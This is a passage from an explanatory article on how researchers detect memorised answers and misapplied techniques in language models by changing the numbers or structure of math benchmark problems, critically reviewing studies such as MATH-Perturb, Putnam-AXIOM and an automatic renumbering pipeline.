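GPT-4 had solved the original problem but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, the reply it was told to give if it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that its answer to the original had added "spurious accuracy" to its score. If they ran the code as printed, the reply could equally have been a reasonable response to a broken question.

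### Making sure the answer changes

The new instances should also have new answers, or a model that recalls the original answer will pass. VAR-MATH's template about the angle between two lines has this problem. The original slopes are 1/3 and 2. For positive slopes a and b, with b the larger, the tangent of the angle is (b − a)/(1 + ab), which is 1 here, so the angle is 45 degrees. Yao and colleagues allow 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 for a, and compute the other slope as b = (1 + a)/(1 − a), which gives 2, 3 and 4. The angle is 45 degrees in all three instances.

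Substituting this b into the formula makes the numerator and denominator both equal to (1 + a²)/(1 − a), so the tangent is 1 and the angle is the same for every a. The template can still catch a solver who combines the slopes by a wrong rule that happens to work for 1/3 and 2.

The tie was probably meant to keep the angle a whole number of degrees, since few pairs of simple slopes give one. Asking for the tangent of the angle instead would make the tie unnecessary. For example, slopes of 1/3 and 3 give a tangent of 4/3, and slopes of 1/3 and 4 give 11/7. The question in every instance would then differ from the original, but the solver would still have to use the relation between slopes and angles.

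Another template asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy an equation. The equation's constants are related so that there is always exactly one pair. Asking for the pair itself would make the answer depend on the constants.

A tester can check for this before running any model, by counting how many of the allowed instances have the same answer as the original:

| Template | Values allowed | Instances where the original answer is still right |
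|---|---|---|
| Letters of SIXTEEN | Word lengths 6 to 16 | 1 in 11 |
| Jen's lottery (with the wording corrected) | 10 to 20 numbers | 1 in 11 |
| Digits of a product of powers | 25 pairs of exponents | 2 in 25 |
| x + y from two equations | Five perfect squares | 1 in 5 |
| Angle between two lines | Three pairs of slopes | All |
| Number of pairs (a, b) | Many sets of tied constants | All |

In the first four rows, these figures include the original constants, which the tester can leave out. For the product of powers, one match would remain, because changing the exponent of 15 from 5 to 6 turns 243 into 729, and the result still has 18 digits.

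A new answer for each instance does not guarantee a good test, because the answer may be easy to copy from the question. The task in another MATH problem is to find the smallest positive integer n for which p(n) and p(n + 1) have a common factor greater than 1, where p(n) = n² − n + 41 is Euler's polynomial. The two values are always odd and differ by 2n, so any prime that divides both must divide n, and therefore 41 as well. The answer is therefore 41, which is already in the question as the polynomial's constant term.

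If the tester replaces 41 with another odd number c, the answer becomes the smallest prime factor of c. The remark about primes makes it natural to choose a prime for c, but then the answer is always c itself, so a solver who copies the constant from the question would be right every time. The tester could instead use c = 35, which requires deleting the remark. The answer is then 5, and copying the constant gives the wrong answer.

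### Building variants automatically

Writing templates by hand takes mathematicians a lot of time. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues gave most of the work to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They started with problems from GSM8K and two sets of simpler word problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, and kept only those that GPT-OSS had answered correctly.

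Their worked example is a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The question is how many she sells altogether.

| Stage | Result for Natalia's clips | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model extracts a formula | April + April/divisor, with April = 48 and divisor = 2 | The formula runs and gives the original answer, 72 |
| The model lists constraints | April's figure is a whole number; the divisor stands for "half as many" | Every variable has a value, a source phrase, a role and a note on whether it may change |
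| The model proposes new values | April = 30, divisor = 5 | The values meet the constraints, and fixed quantities stay the same |
| A program computes the new answer | 30 + 30/5 = 36 | The result is a valid number |
| The model lists edits to the text | "48" becomes "30" and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many" | Each old phrase occurs in the original, and no two edits overlap |
| A program makes the edits | The finished question | The new quantities appear and the old phrases are gone |

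The model never computes the new answer or freely rewrites the question, which limits the damage a single mistake can do. For example, replacing "half as many" with "5 clips" would produce a readable question whose answer is 35 instead of 36.

Repeated mentions of a quantity cause a similar problem. In one question, chairs have "a capacity of two people each", and later "the rest each had two people". If the model edits only the first phrase, the text contradicts itself and no longer fits the new answer. Barker and colleagues therefore ask the model to list every phrase that refers to a quantity. After the last stage, they run a further audit and discard questions with leftover phrases, missing quantities or garbled wording.

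The audit and the earlier checks removed 61% of the GSM8K problems, leaving 732 of 1,885. They removed only 6% of MAWPS and 4% of MultiArith, which are simpler sets. Barker and colleagues attribute the difference to GSM8K's longer and more varied wording. The surviving GSM8K variants probably come from problems whose text is easy to edit, so they are not a fair sample of the benchmark.

### A formula can be right by coincidence too

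The check on the formula uses only the original numbers, so a wrong formula that happens to give the right answer for those numbers will pass, just as a wrong method can pass an ordinary benchmark.

A wrong formula could easily have passed in one of the paper's MultiArith problems. Vanessa picks 17 carrots, her mother picks 14, and 24 of the carrots are good, so 17 + 14 − 24 = 7 are bad. Subtracting Vanessa's carrots from the good ones also gives 24 − 17 = 7, so that formula would have passed too. The new version changes the numbers to 18, 15 and 20. The correct answer is then 13, but the wrong formula would have put 2 in the answer key. The model found the right formula, so the key is correct.

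One remedy is to have two people or models write the formula separately, then compare the results on several sets of new numbers. Two independent formulas that are both wrong will rarely agree on every set, unless both writers misread the question in the same way. Someone still has to read a sample of the finished questions, because comparing formulas would not reveal a fault like the one in the lottery template. Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks and recommend more systematic manual audits.

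Errors in the answer key matter more when the measured effect is small. GPT-OSS got 12% of the surviving GSM8K variants wrong, so if even 3% of the key's answers were wrong, they could account for a quarter of those failures.

The original answer key can also be wrong. MATH gives 1 as the only solution of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, although −2 also works. Srivastava and colleagues found such errors while rewriting the problems as code, and noticed that some models' answers matched the faulty key. Such a match may indicate recall, but a solver could also overlook −2. Barker and colleagues' check would reject a correct formula for such a problem, because it rejects any formula that disagrees with the key.

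### Random instances or a deliberate search

A template with several variables can have thousands of instances, and testers can only use a few. They usually draw these at random. This gives a fair estimate of how often a model succeeds across the template, but it can easily miss a small group of instances on which the model fails.

A tester who suspects a particular wrong method can choose instances where that method gives a wrong answer. For testers who don't suspect a particular method, Mondorf and colleagues propose logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS), which searches a template's instances for the ones that are hardest for a given model.

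The search needs a measure of difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues collect up to 200 of the model's correct responses to other instances of the same template, then measure how far a new response departs from them. One version of this measure counts the words, numbers and symbols that must change to turn the new response into the nearest correct one.

The other version, which they use for the search, compares the model's internal activity instead. While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text. Mondorf and colleagues take these from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and average them over the whole response to get a single list, h. They do the same for the correct responses, and calculate the mean of the results, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much they vary and in which directions. The distance, a form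 of the Mahalanobis distance, is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Dividing by the covariance, in effect, means that a departure counts for more in a direction where correct responses hardly differ from each other.

To test the measure, Mondorf and colleagues took 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, FinChain (finance problems) and EngTrace (engineering problems), and generated 1,000 instances of each template. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. When a wrong and a right response from Llama-3.1-8B to the same template were compared, the wrong one had the larger distance in 80% of pairs on GSM-Symbolic, 78% on EngTrace and 74% on FinChain. These figures are usually written as AUCs (0.80 for 80%), where 0.5 is chance. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is under a model, had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.48 on the responses.

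The search is a beam search that keeps the 16 hardest instances found so far. In each of 15 rounds, the program creates candidates by changing one name, number or other detail at a time in each of the 16, and adds some random instances. It then selects 16 candidates for each instance in the beam, choosing some at random and the rest by a quick score based only on the text of the question. The model answers these candidates, and the program keeps the 16 instances with the largest distances. It can try up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 instances of each template.

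The score based only on a question's wording and numbers predicts errors poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, so the method relies mostly on the model's own responses. It is hard to use on commercial models because outsiders can't see their hidden states. The version that compares texts would still work on those models, and it predicts errors almost as well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B.

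The search finds many more failures than random sampling does. On GSM-Symbolic, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 2.2% lower than on the original GSM8K problems when the instances were random, and 9.0% lower when they came from the search. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%. Mondorf and colleagues report differences of up to a factor of five. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically got every instance in the beam wrong.

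These results describe a model's worst-case reliability. They do not show that its method is invalid, because a search for failures also collects random slips. Suppose a model uses a valid method but slips at random on 2% of instances. It would make about 77 mistakes in 3,840 instances, almost five times as many as the beam holds. A tester who looked only at the final 16 instances could find an accuracy of zero.

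Two of Qwen-2.5-7B's failures on one template show the difference. In the problem, Sofia writes out the 24 letters of the Korean alphabet nine times, then writes half of them once, then writes everything again. The model correctly calculated 216 + 12 = 228 letters for the first part. Its method was valid, but it added the second 228 incorrectly and gave the total as 356 instead of 456.

In the other case, which had a larger distance, Kimia does the same with "the alphabet", but the question doesn't give the number of letters. The model supplied 26, but then had Kimia write the alphabet 26 times instead of nine and got 1,014. The correct answer for a 26-letter alphabet is 494. The model's reasoning did go wrong here, but this instance also left out a number that the Korean version had included, so the search had found a gap in the template as well as a weakness in the model.

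## Changing the numbers to detect recalled answers

A model that has memorised 27 as the answer to the cyclists' problem should answer incorrectly when the distance changes from 45 to 60 miles. Some of the errors it could make are much better evidence of recall than others.

The strongest evidence of recall is that the model still gives the original answer after the numbers have been changed to make it wrong. That answer probably came from the original problem, unless another error happened to produce the same number. Somewhat weaker evidence is that changing the numbers lowers accuracy on problems the model trained on but not on comparable problems that are new to it. Awkward wording or harder arithmetic would usually lower both scores. A drop in accuracy without this comparison is the weakest evidence, because it could have many causes besides recall.

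### Old answers rarely come back

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited problems from the hardest level of MATH, each in two ways. The original method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one. The simple edits mostly change numbers, though a few ask for a related quantity or add or remove a minor condition. The students kept every edit small and made sure that it changed the answer. A second student checked each new answer, and the team rechecked every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. This left 279 problems, each with a simple and a hard version.

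Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from early 2025 or before, without letting them run code. On the simple edits, the models gave 2,438 wrong answers, of which only 110 (4.5%) matched the answer to the original problem. The share ranged from 0 of 14 for o1-mini to 4 of 48 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Even some of the 110 may be coincidences, since many competition answers are small whole numbers. Huang and colleagues also compared the wording of the responses and found almost no word-for-word recitation. In at least one case, though, MAmmoTH2-8B, a small mathematics model, answered an edited problem with text that differed by about 0.2% from its response to the original.

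Newer models show the same pattern outside mathematics. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Written rules kept the new texts consistent. For example, if an article gives 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented figures must also add up.

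Some of the questions require inference, such as arithmetic or working with dates. When the answers to these questions changed, all nine models did worse on the invented texts, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate overall, lost 7.8 points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong answers matched the real-world answer. Familiar material therefore helps the models in some way other than by supplying the answer, but Tighidet and colleagues do not determine how.

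Part of the drop may have little to do with reasoning. Scores also fell, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, on questions that only required finding a fact stated in the text, so unfamiliar names and figures may be harder to read accurately. Memory may also interfere. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered, possibly because the models had been recalling facts about the remaining real names that contradicted the text.

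### Answering without any working

Models give the original answer to a changed problem much more often when they have to answer immediately. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, from January 2026, tested three models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate its reasoning model R1. The team used 250 problems from GSM8K in 11 languages. For each model and language, they kept the problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts while giving only an answer, because these successes could come from either memory or calculation that the model didn't write out.

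The team then made two versions of each problem. In one, a program changed a single number, usually by 1 or 2. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the text but kept all the numbers. A model that calculates should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. A model that recalls the answer from the wording might do the opposite. For the largest model in English, the results were:

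| Test | Answer only | With written working |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% |
| Gave the correct answer after rewording | 81% | 99% |

The figures in the first row overstate recall. The team counted a problem as recalled if any of ten attempts gave the old answer. When a model answers without writing out its working, its calculations are rough, and changing one number by 1 may barely change the correct answer, so ten guesses near the new answer can easily include the old one. Some edits also left the answer unchanged, for instance by changing a number that the solution doesn't use. Gemini gave the same answer before and after the edit in about 10% of cases. Unless Gemini was also recalling answers, up to half of the 20% in the right-hand column could be correct answers to the edited problems.

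The 81% is also hard to interpret. A problem entered the test if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts, so the model would probably have failed on some problems even if the team had asked them again unchanged. When the models wrote out their working, rewording the problems did almost no harm. This fits the paper's conclusion that the models mostly recompute, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also recognise a familiar problem in new words.

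### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A tester looking for a selective drop needs to know which problems the model has seen. MATH helps because it has a training set, which developers often train on, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out. Of the 279 problems in MATH-Perturb, 164 come from the training set and 115 from the test set. The table gives accuracy before and after the simple edits.

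| Model | Training-set problems | Test-set problems |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.4% → 26.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3% → 42.1% | 27.0% → 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.7% → 87.8% | 92.2% → 95.7% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B, an open mathematics model, shows the clearest selective drop. It solved 53 of the 164 training-set problems in their original form and 12 after the edits, while its score on the 115 test-set problems rose from 6 to 9. Because it did about equally badly on both groups with new numbers, nearly all of its advantage on the training-set problems came from having seen them with their original numbers, not from their being easier.

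Yet MetaMath rarely gave the original answers. It failed at least 41 training-set problems that it had solved before the numbers were changed, but only 13 of its errors in the whole test repeated the original answer, so it gave a different wrong answer on at least 28 of those problems. It may have started on a remembered solution, put in the new numbers and then made a mistake. A tester who searched only for original answers would have missed most of the recall in this model.

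o1-mini barely moved, with one more training-set problem wrong and three more test-set problems right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a similar amount on both groups, so its drop is not selective. Huang and colleagues note that Functional MATH had produced relative drops of 58% to 80% with earlier models, and take their own smaller gaps as a sign of progress.

The comparison only works if the test set is new to the model. MATH-500 is not new to Qwen2.5, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* showed by truncating its questions. When Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the MATH-500 question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly, which gives an idea of how often guessing succeeds.

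On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which are newer than the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any question and answered only 2% correctly. Similarly, when given 60% of the text, it completed 6 of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME and none from the 2025 AIME. An instruction-tuned version of the model lost accuracy on both groups in MATH-Perturb, by 9.2 points on training-set problems and 4.3 points on test-set problems. It may have seen both groups before and recalled the answers, which would lower its accuracy on both when the problems were changed.

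Truncated questions show that a model has seen a problem, but not that it relies on memory when it gets the whole text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* looks for evidence of such reliance by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. Other researchers had found that this model improves on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewards its answers at random. The paper reproduces this result and then repeats the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions of five and ten steps, where only correct rewards steadily improve the model. It concludes that random rewards had helped the model retrieve stored answers to MATH-500.

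However, the two sets of problems are not closely matched. Long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, and the team rewarded partial accuracy on them instead of marking answers right or wrong. The model also started with a low score on MATH-500 because it did badly with the chat format. Much of its gain from training only brought it back to what it scored without that format.

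### Making a model memorise on purpose

Testers can make sure a model has seen the original problems by training it on them. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Putnam-AXIOM* with questions from the Putnam Competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students in North America. Their benchmark has 522 problems, and they wrote programs that produce altered versions of 100 of them. Before the extra training, a model solved 23% of the 100 originals and 12% of the altered versions. Afterwards it solved 80% and 33%, so the gap grew from 11 to 47 percentage points.

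New numbers can't account for all of this gap. Only 37 of the 100 programs change constants. The other 63 change only variable names and some wording, so the answer stays the same. A model that gave its stored answers regardless of wording would have kept at least 43 of its 80 correct answers (80 − 37). The trained model got 33, so at least ten of its failures came from new letters and phrasing alone, which shows that what it had memorised depended heavily on the exact text.

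Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, had already tried to express this kind of fragility as a single number. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. They trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed. Their memorization score is

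accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. A model that solves 80 of 100 puzzles, but only 30 of those 80 after the change, scores 0.8 × (1 − 30/80) = 0.5. On eight-person puzzles from their training data, the models' scores reached about 50%.

A solver can also get a high score by being unreliable. If it has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% without remembering anything. The score therefore means little without a comparison, and Xie and colleagues generally found higher scores on training puzzles than on unseen ones. Another of their changes, making knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers, pushed Llama3-8B's score to about 80%. This may be because the model still treated knights as honest, a habit it would have learned from ordinary language rather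 than by memorizing particular puzzles.

While the models memorised puzzles, they also learned to solve more unseen ones, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those they had trained on.

### When accuracy merely falls

Barker and colleagues published the results of their automatic renumbering in June 2026. On MAWPS and MultiArith, the two sets of simpler word problems, all three models they tested got at least 96.6% of the variants right. On GSM8K they report drops of 12 to 26 points, but the way they selected the problems inflated two of those drops.

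The team measured every model's drop from a starting point of 100% because GPT-OSS-120B had solved all 1,885 of the original problems used. That starting point is right for GPT-OSS but too high for the other two models, which had not solved all of these problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the full set of 2,000 originals, and GPT-OSS missed 115, so DeepSeek-R1 solved between 1,544 and 1,659 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. Its starting point was therefore between 81.9% and 88.0%. The last column below applies this correction.

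| Model | All 2,000 originals | 732 GSM8K variants | Reported drop (points) | Corrected drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 | 1.3 to 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 | 6.0 to 12.1 |

The correction assumes that the 732 problems with usable variants are typical of all 1,885. If they were easier than average, the models scored higher on the original versions than the correction assumes, and the real drops are larger. Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably somewhat high, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time.

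Faulty variants could account for some of the remaining drop. In one of the paper's samples, about wedding decorations, each table needs "$3 place settings ($12 each to rent)". The dollar sign before the 3 is a mistake that passed all the checks. Most readers would still work out that each table has three settings and reach the intended total of $4,350, but a less obvious mistake could make a question unanswerable.

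GPT-OSS may also have had an advantage, since it wrote the formulas behind the answer key. If it misread a question the same way when it wrote the formula and when it took the test, its mistake would match the key and the other models' correct answers would not. Someone could check for this by reading the variants that only GPT-OSS got right and those that all three models missed. Barker and colleagues also warn that some long responses broke off early or ended in a form that the marking program could not read.

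Recall is only one of several possible explanations for these drops. Barker and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their scores don't separate answers to the original problem from other errors. Their test also has no group of unseen problems to compare with GSM8K.

The Putnam results have similar limits. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved 41.9% of the 522 original problems, the best result in the study. Gulati and colleagues report its drop on the altered versions as 19.6 points in their abstract and 17% in their results section. The other models also declined, ten of them by clearly more than chance would explain. But for the 63 problems whose answers stay the same, a stored answer would still be correct. A drop there could mean that the models failed to recognise a problem they had memorised, or that the new wording was less clear.

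### What new numbers miss

A model that has memorised a method instead of an answer can pass any of these tests. One of the Putnam problems, from 2011, defines a kind of path called a growing spiral and asks how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 can never be the end of such a path. Gulati and colleagues change 2011 to 4680, which changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398, but a model that has memorised the method for the original problem can use it to solve the new one.

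If the coordinates run from 0 to n, the answer is 5n − 2. The difficult part is working out which points the paths cannot reach, and these points follow the same pattern for every large n. A model that remembers the pattern from a published solution only has to count the points, so it would get every renumbered version right without knowing why the paths cannot reach them.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how well a worked solution carries over to new numbers. Before posing a problem with a simple edit, they showed the model the original problem and its solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2%, and GPT-4o's from 62.0% to 77.1%. When they instead showed the models a random problem from the same branch of mathematics, accuracy was only 62.4% and 63.1%. A model that has memorised the original solution could get much the same help from memory.

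This may be what happened with Mathstral-7B, Mistral's open mathematics model. It scored about 16 points higher on training-set problems than on test-set problems, and still 14 points higher after the simple edits. The training-set problems don't seem to be easier, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini all did slightly worse on the edited training-set problems than on the edited test-set problems. Mathstral had probably learned methods from the training set that also work with other numbers.

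Remembering a method is not a fault in itself, and students are supposed to do it. It leads to wrong answers when the solver applies the method to a similar-looking problem that needs a different method. The hard edits in MATH-Perturb create such problems.

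## Changing the structure to detect techniques applied out of place

A solver who has memorised the formula Du/(u + v) correctly answers every version of the cyclists' problem that changes only the numbers. But suppose Beth leaves city B riding away from A instead of towards it. Alicia now gains 18 − 12 = 6 miles on her each hour, so she takes 7.5 hours to make up the 45 miles. She catches Beth 135 miles from A, but the memorised formula still gives 27.

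The formula works at any speeds as long as the riders approach each other, but the solver doesn't know about this condition. To expose the gap, the tester has to change the feature that the technique relies on and leave nearly everything else alone, so that the problem still looks like one the technique solves.

### Small edits that break a method

MATH-Perturb makes hard edits of this kind to 279 competition problems. An example from Huang and colleagues asks for all the values that y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1) can take. The numerator is (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction reduces to x + 2. Since x cannot be −1, y can be anything except 1. A simple edit changes the denominator to x + 2, and the same method shows that y can be anything except −1.

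The hard edit changes the denominator to x, so nothing cancels and y = x + 3 + 2/x. The sum x + 2/x is at least 2√2 for positive x and at most −2√2 for negative x, so y never lies between 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) and 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83). GPT-4o noted only that y grows without limit in both directions and that x cannot be 0, then answered that y can be anything except 0. But y is 0 when x is −1, and no value of x makes y equal 3.

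Huang and colleagues present this as a shortcut that works on the first two versions and fails on the third. But GPT-4o's printed answers to the first two are also wrong, because they exclude the forbidden value of x (−1 and then −2) instead of the forbidden value of y (1 and then −1). The example shows what a hard edit does, but not a valid technique applied out of place.

The annotators made these edits in several ways. They raised the degree of a polynomial to make it harder to factorise, removed a condition that had made the problem symmetrical, or relaxed a restriction so that the solution had to cover more cases. They also made some numbers too large for a solver to check every case one by one. This last kind of edit tests something different, since checking every case is still a valid method and just takes too long.

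To confirm that the hard versions still resembled the originals, Huang and colleagues compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. For each hard version, they ranked all 279 originals by similarity. The right original scored 1 if it came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average was 0.986, compared with 0.995 for the simple edits. Since the right original scored at most 1/2 when it didn't come first, it must have come first for at least 271 of the 279 hard versions. A model that relies on wording could therefore easily mistake a hard version for its original.

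### Scores on the hard edits

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The newest of them dates from December 2024.

| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
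| Mathstral-7B | 36.6% | 36.2% | 14.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the gap between the first and last. Both kinds of edit change the answer, so a stored answer doesn't help with either, and the gap between them measures the effect of breaking the method. For o1-mini, this gap is 16.5 points.

After the simple edits, Mathstral-7B still scored 14 points higher on training-set problems than on test-set problems, probably because it had learned methods that work with other numbers. After the hard edits, the gap shrank to 4 points (27 of 164 training-set problems against 14 of 115 test-set problems). That fits the explanation, since a learned method doesn't help when an edit makes it invalid. But both scores were also so low that there was less room for a gap.

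The stronger models show no such pattern. Between the simple and hard edits, GPT-4o lost about as many points on training-set problems as on test-set problems, and o1-mini lost fewer on training-set problems (14 against 20). These models may still misapply techniques. Cancelling a common factor, for example, is useful in thousands of problems, so a model could apply it out of place in a problem it has never seen. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar problems therefore works well for detecting stored answers, but much less well for detecting stored techniques.

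### Where a solution returns to the old problem

Written solutions sometimes show the exact step at which a model goes back to the original problem. In one MATH problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

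In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be second, and that person's two neighbours can be first and third in two ways, so 20 choices are favourable and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed both conditions correctly, then wrote that all three people must sit consecutively. This is true, but it is weaker than the two conditions together, because it also allows the third presenter to sit in the middle, which separates the first and second. From that step on, the model was solving the original problem, and it answered 1/12.

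Huang and colleagues posed the hard version to Claude 20 times. It answered correctly ten times, and only three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

In their other main example, the original problem asks for all whole numbers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version replaces the 4 and the 2 inside the brackets with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest solution. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both instead of just 10. Its technique was sound, but it answered the original problem's question, or perhaps a more common one, since many problems ask for all solutions.

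### Sorting errors by hand

To estimate how common such lapses are, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, choosing hard versions where the model had solved the original or the simple edit. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization. They argue from this that memorization becomes more prominent as models improve, because stronger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

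Twenty cases are too few to support that. Even if they were a random sample, eight out of 20 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and five out of 20 would fit one from about 10% to 50%, so the difference between the models could easily be chance. A larger share also doesn't mean more errors. o1-mini had 56 errors of the relevant kind and Claude had 115, so at face value the percentages imply about 22 memorization errors for o1-mini and 29 for Claude.

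The sorting also requires judgment, because a solution that ignores a new condition looks the same whether the model remembered the old problem or read carelessly.

### Giving the model the old solution

If remembered solutions mislead models, putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt should mislead them too. Huang and colleagues tested this on the hard versions.

| Model | Without the solution | With the solution | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
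|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78.5% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.1% | 79.2% | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

They conclude that the old solution supplies useful mathematics for some problems and misleads the model on others. The last column probably overstates how often it misleads. Claude solved the round-table problem in only half of its attempts, so some answers would have changed from right to wrong if the team had asked again. To measure this effect, they would have to pose the hard versions twice without the old solution and subtract the right-to-wrong changes that occur anyway.

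The overall scores are stronger evidence. The original solution raised Claude's accuracy by 25 points on the simple edits but by 11 on the hard ones. GPT-4o's gains were 15 and 4 points. So a worked solution helps much less when its method no longer applies. But the original solution still helped more than a random one from the same branch of mathematics, with which Claude scored 40.9% and GPT-4o 37.3%.

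### Are the edited problems simply harder?

One objection is that hard edits produce harder problems, on which every solver does worse. Huang and colleagues told their annotators to make problems that need deeper understanding, and they accept the lower scores as evidence that the set is more difficult. Other researchers have since used the set on that basis. For instance, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the pairs to check whether a program that predicts difficulty ranks the hard version above the simple one.

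How much accuracy a model loses on harder problems depends on its ability. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote contest problems to make them harder. On 40 AMC problems, DeepSeek-V3.1's correct answers fell from 35 to 34, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 24 to 13. Qwen's drop may partly reflect recall of the original problems, but a small model would struggle with harder problems anyway. A fall from 94% to 78% alone is therefore not evidence of recall.

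The wrong answers can help show whether a solver treated the edited problem as the original or just found it harder. If the problem is only harder, the wrong answers should vary, but a solver that treats it as the original should often give the original answer. For the three reasoning models in the test (o1-mini, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), the original answer made up 3 of 73 errors on the simple edits (4%) and 24 of 198 on the hard ones (12%). Across all 18 models the rise was smaller, from 4.5% to 6.5%.

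This is better evidence than the drop, but it is also imperfect because many hard edits add a condition. A solver who overlooks that condition will give the old answer even without having seen the old problem. For example, anyone who forgets about the order of the presenters gets the old answer, 1/12.

A control could separate these explanations. For each hard version, mathematicians would write a new problem that is equally difficult but doesn't resemble any published one. They would check that the difficulty matches by giving both problems to students who don't know the original. If a model does worse on the hard version than on the new problem, the hard version's resemblance to a famous problem is the likely cause. If the model does equally badly on both, difficulty is enough to explain the failure.

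The old answers need a separate control. The mathematicians could write a new pair of problems that differ by one condition, pose only the stricter one, and count how often a model gives the answer to the looser one. This would show how often models overlook a condition when they have no earlier problem to recall. Huang and colleagues included neither control.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. It used AI agents to rewrite standard computer-science problems until models found them harder. On problems that have fast solution methods, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% to 56.4%. Some of the largest drops were on problems that the models had solved almost perfectly in their textbook wording, including one where accuracy fell 52 points from 99%. This suggests that familiarity was a cause, but high scores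 also have more room to fall, and the rewriting may have made these problems harder as well as less familiar.

### Edits that make a problem easier

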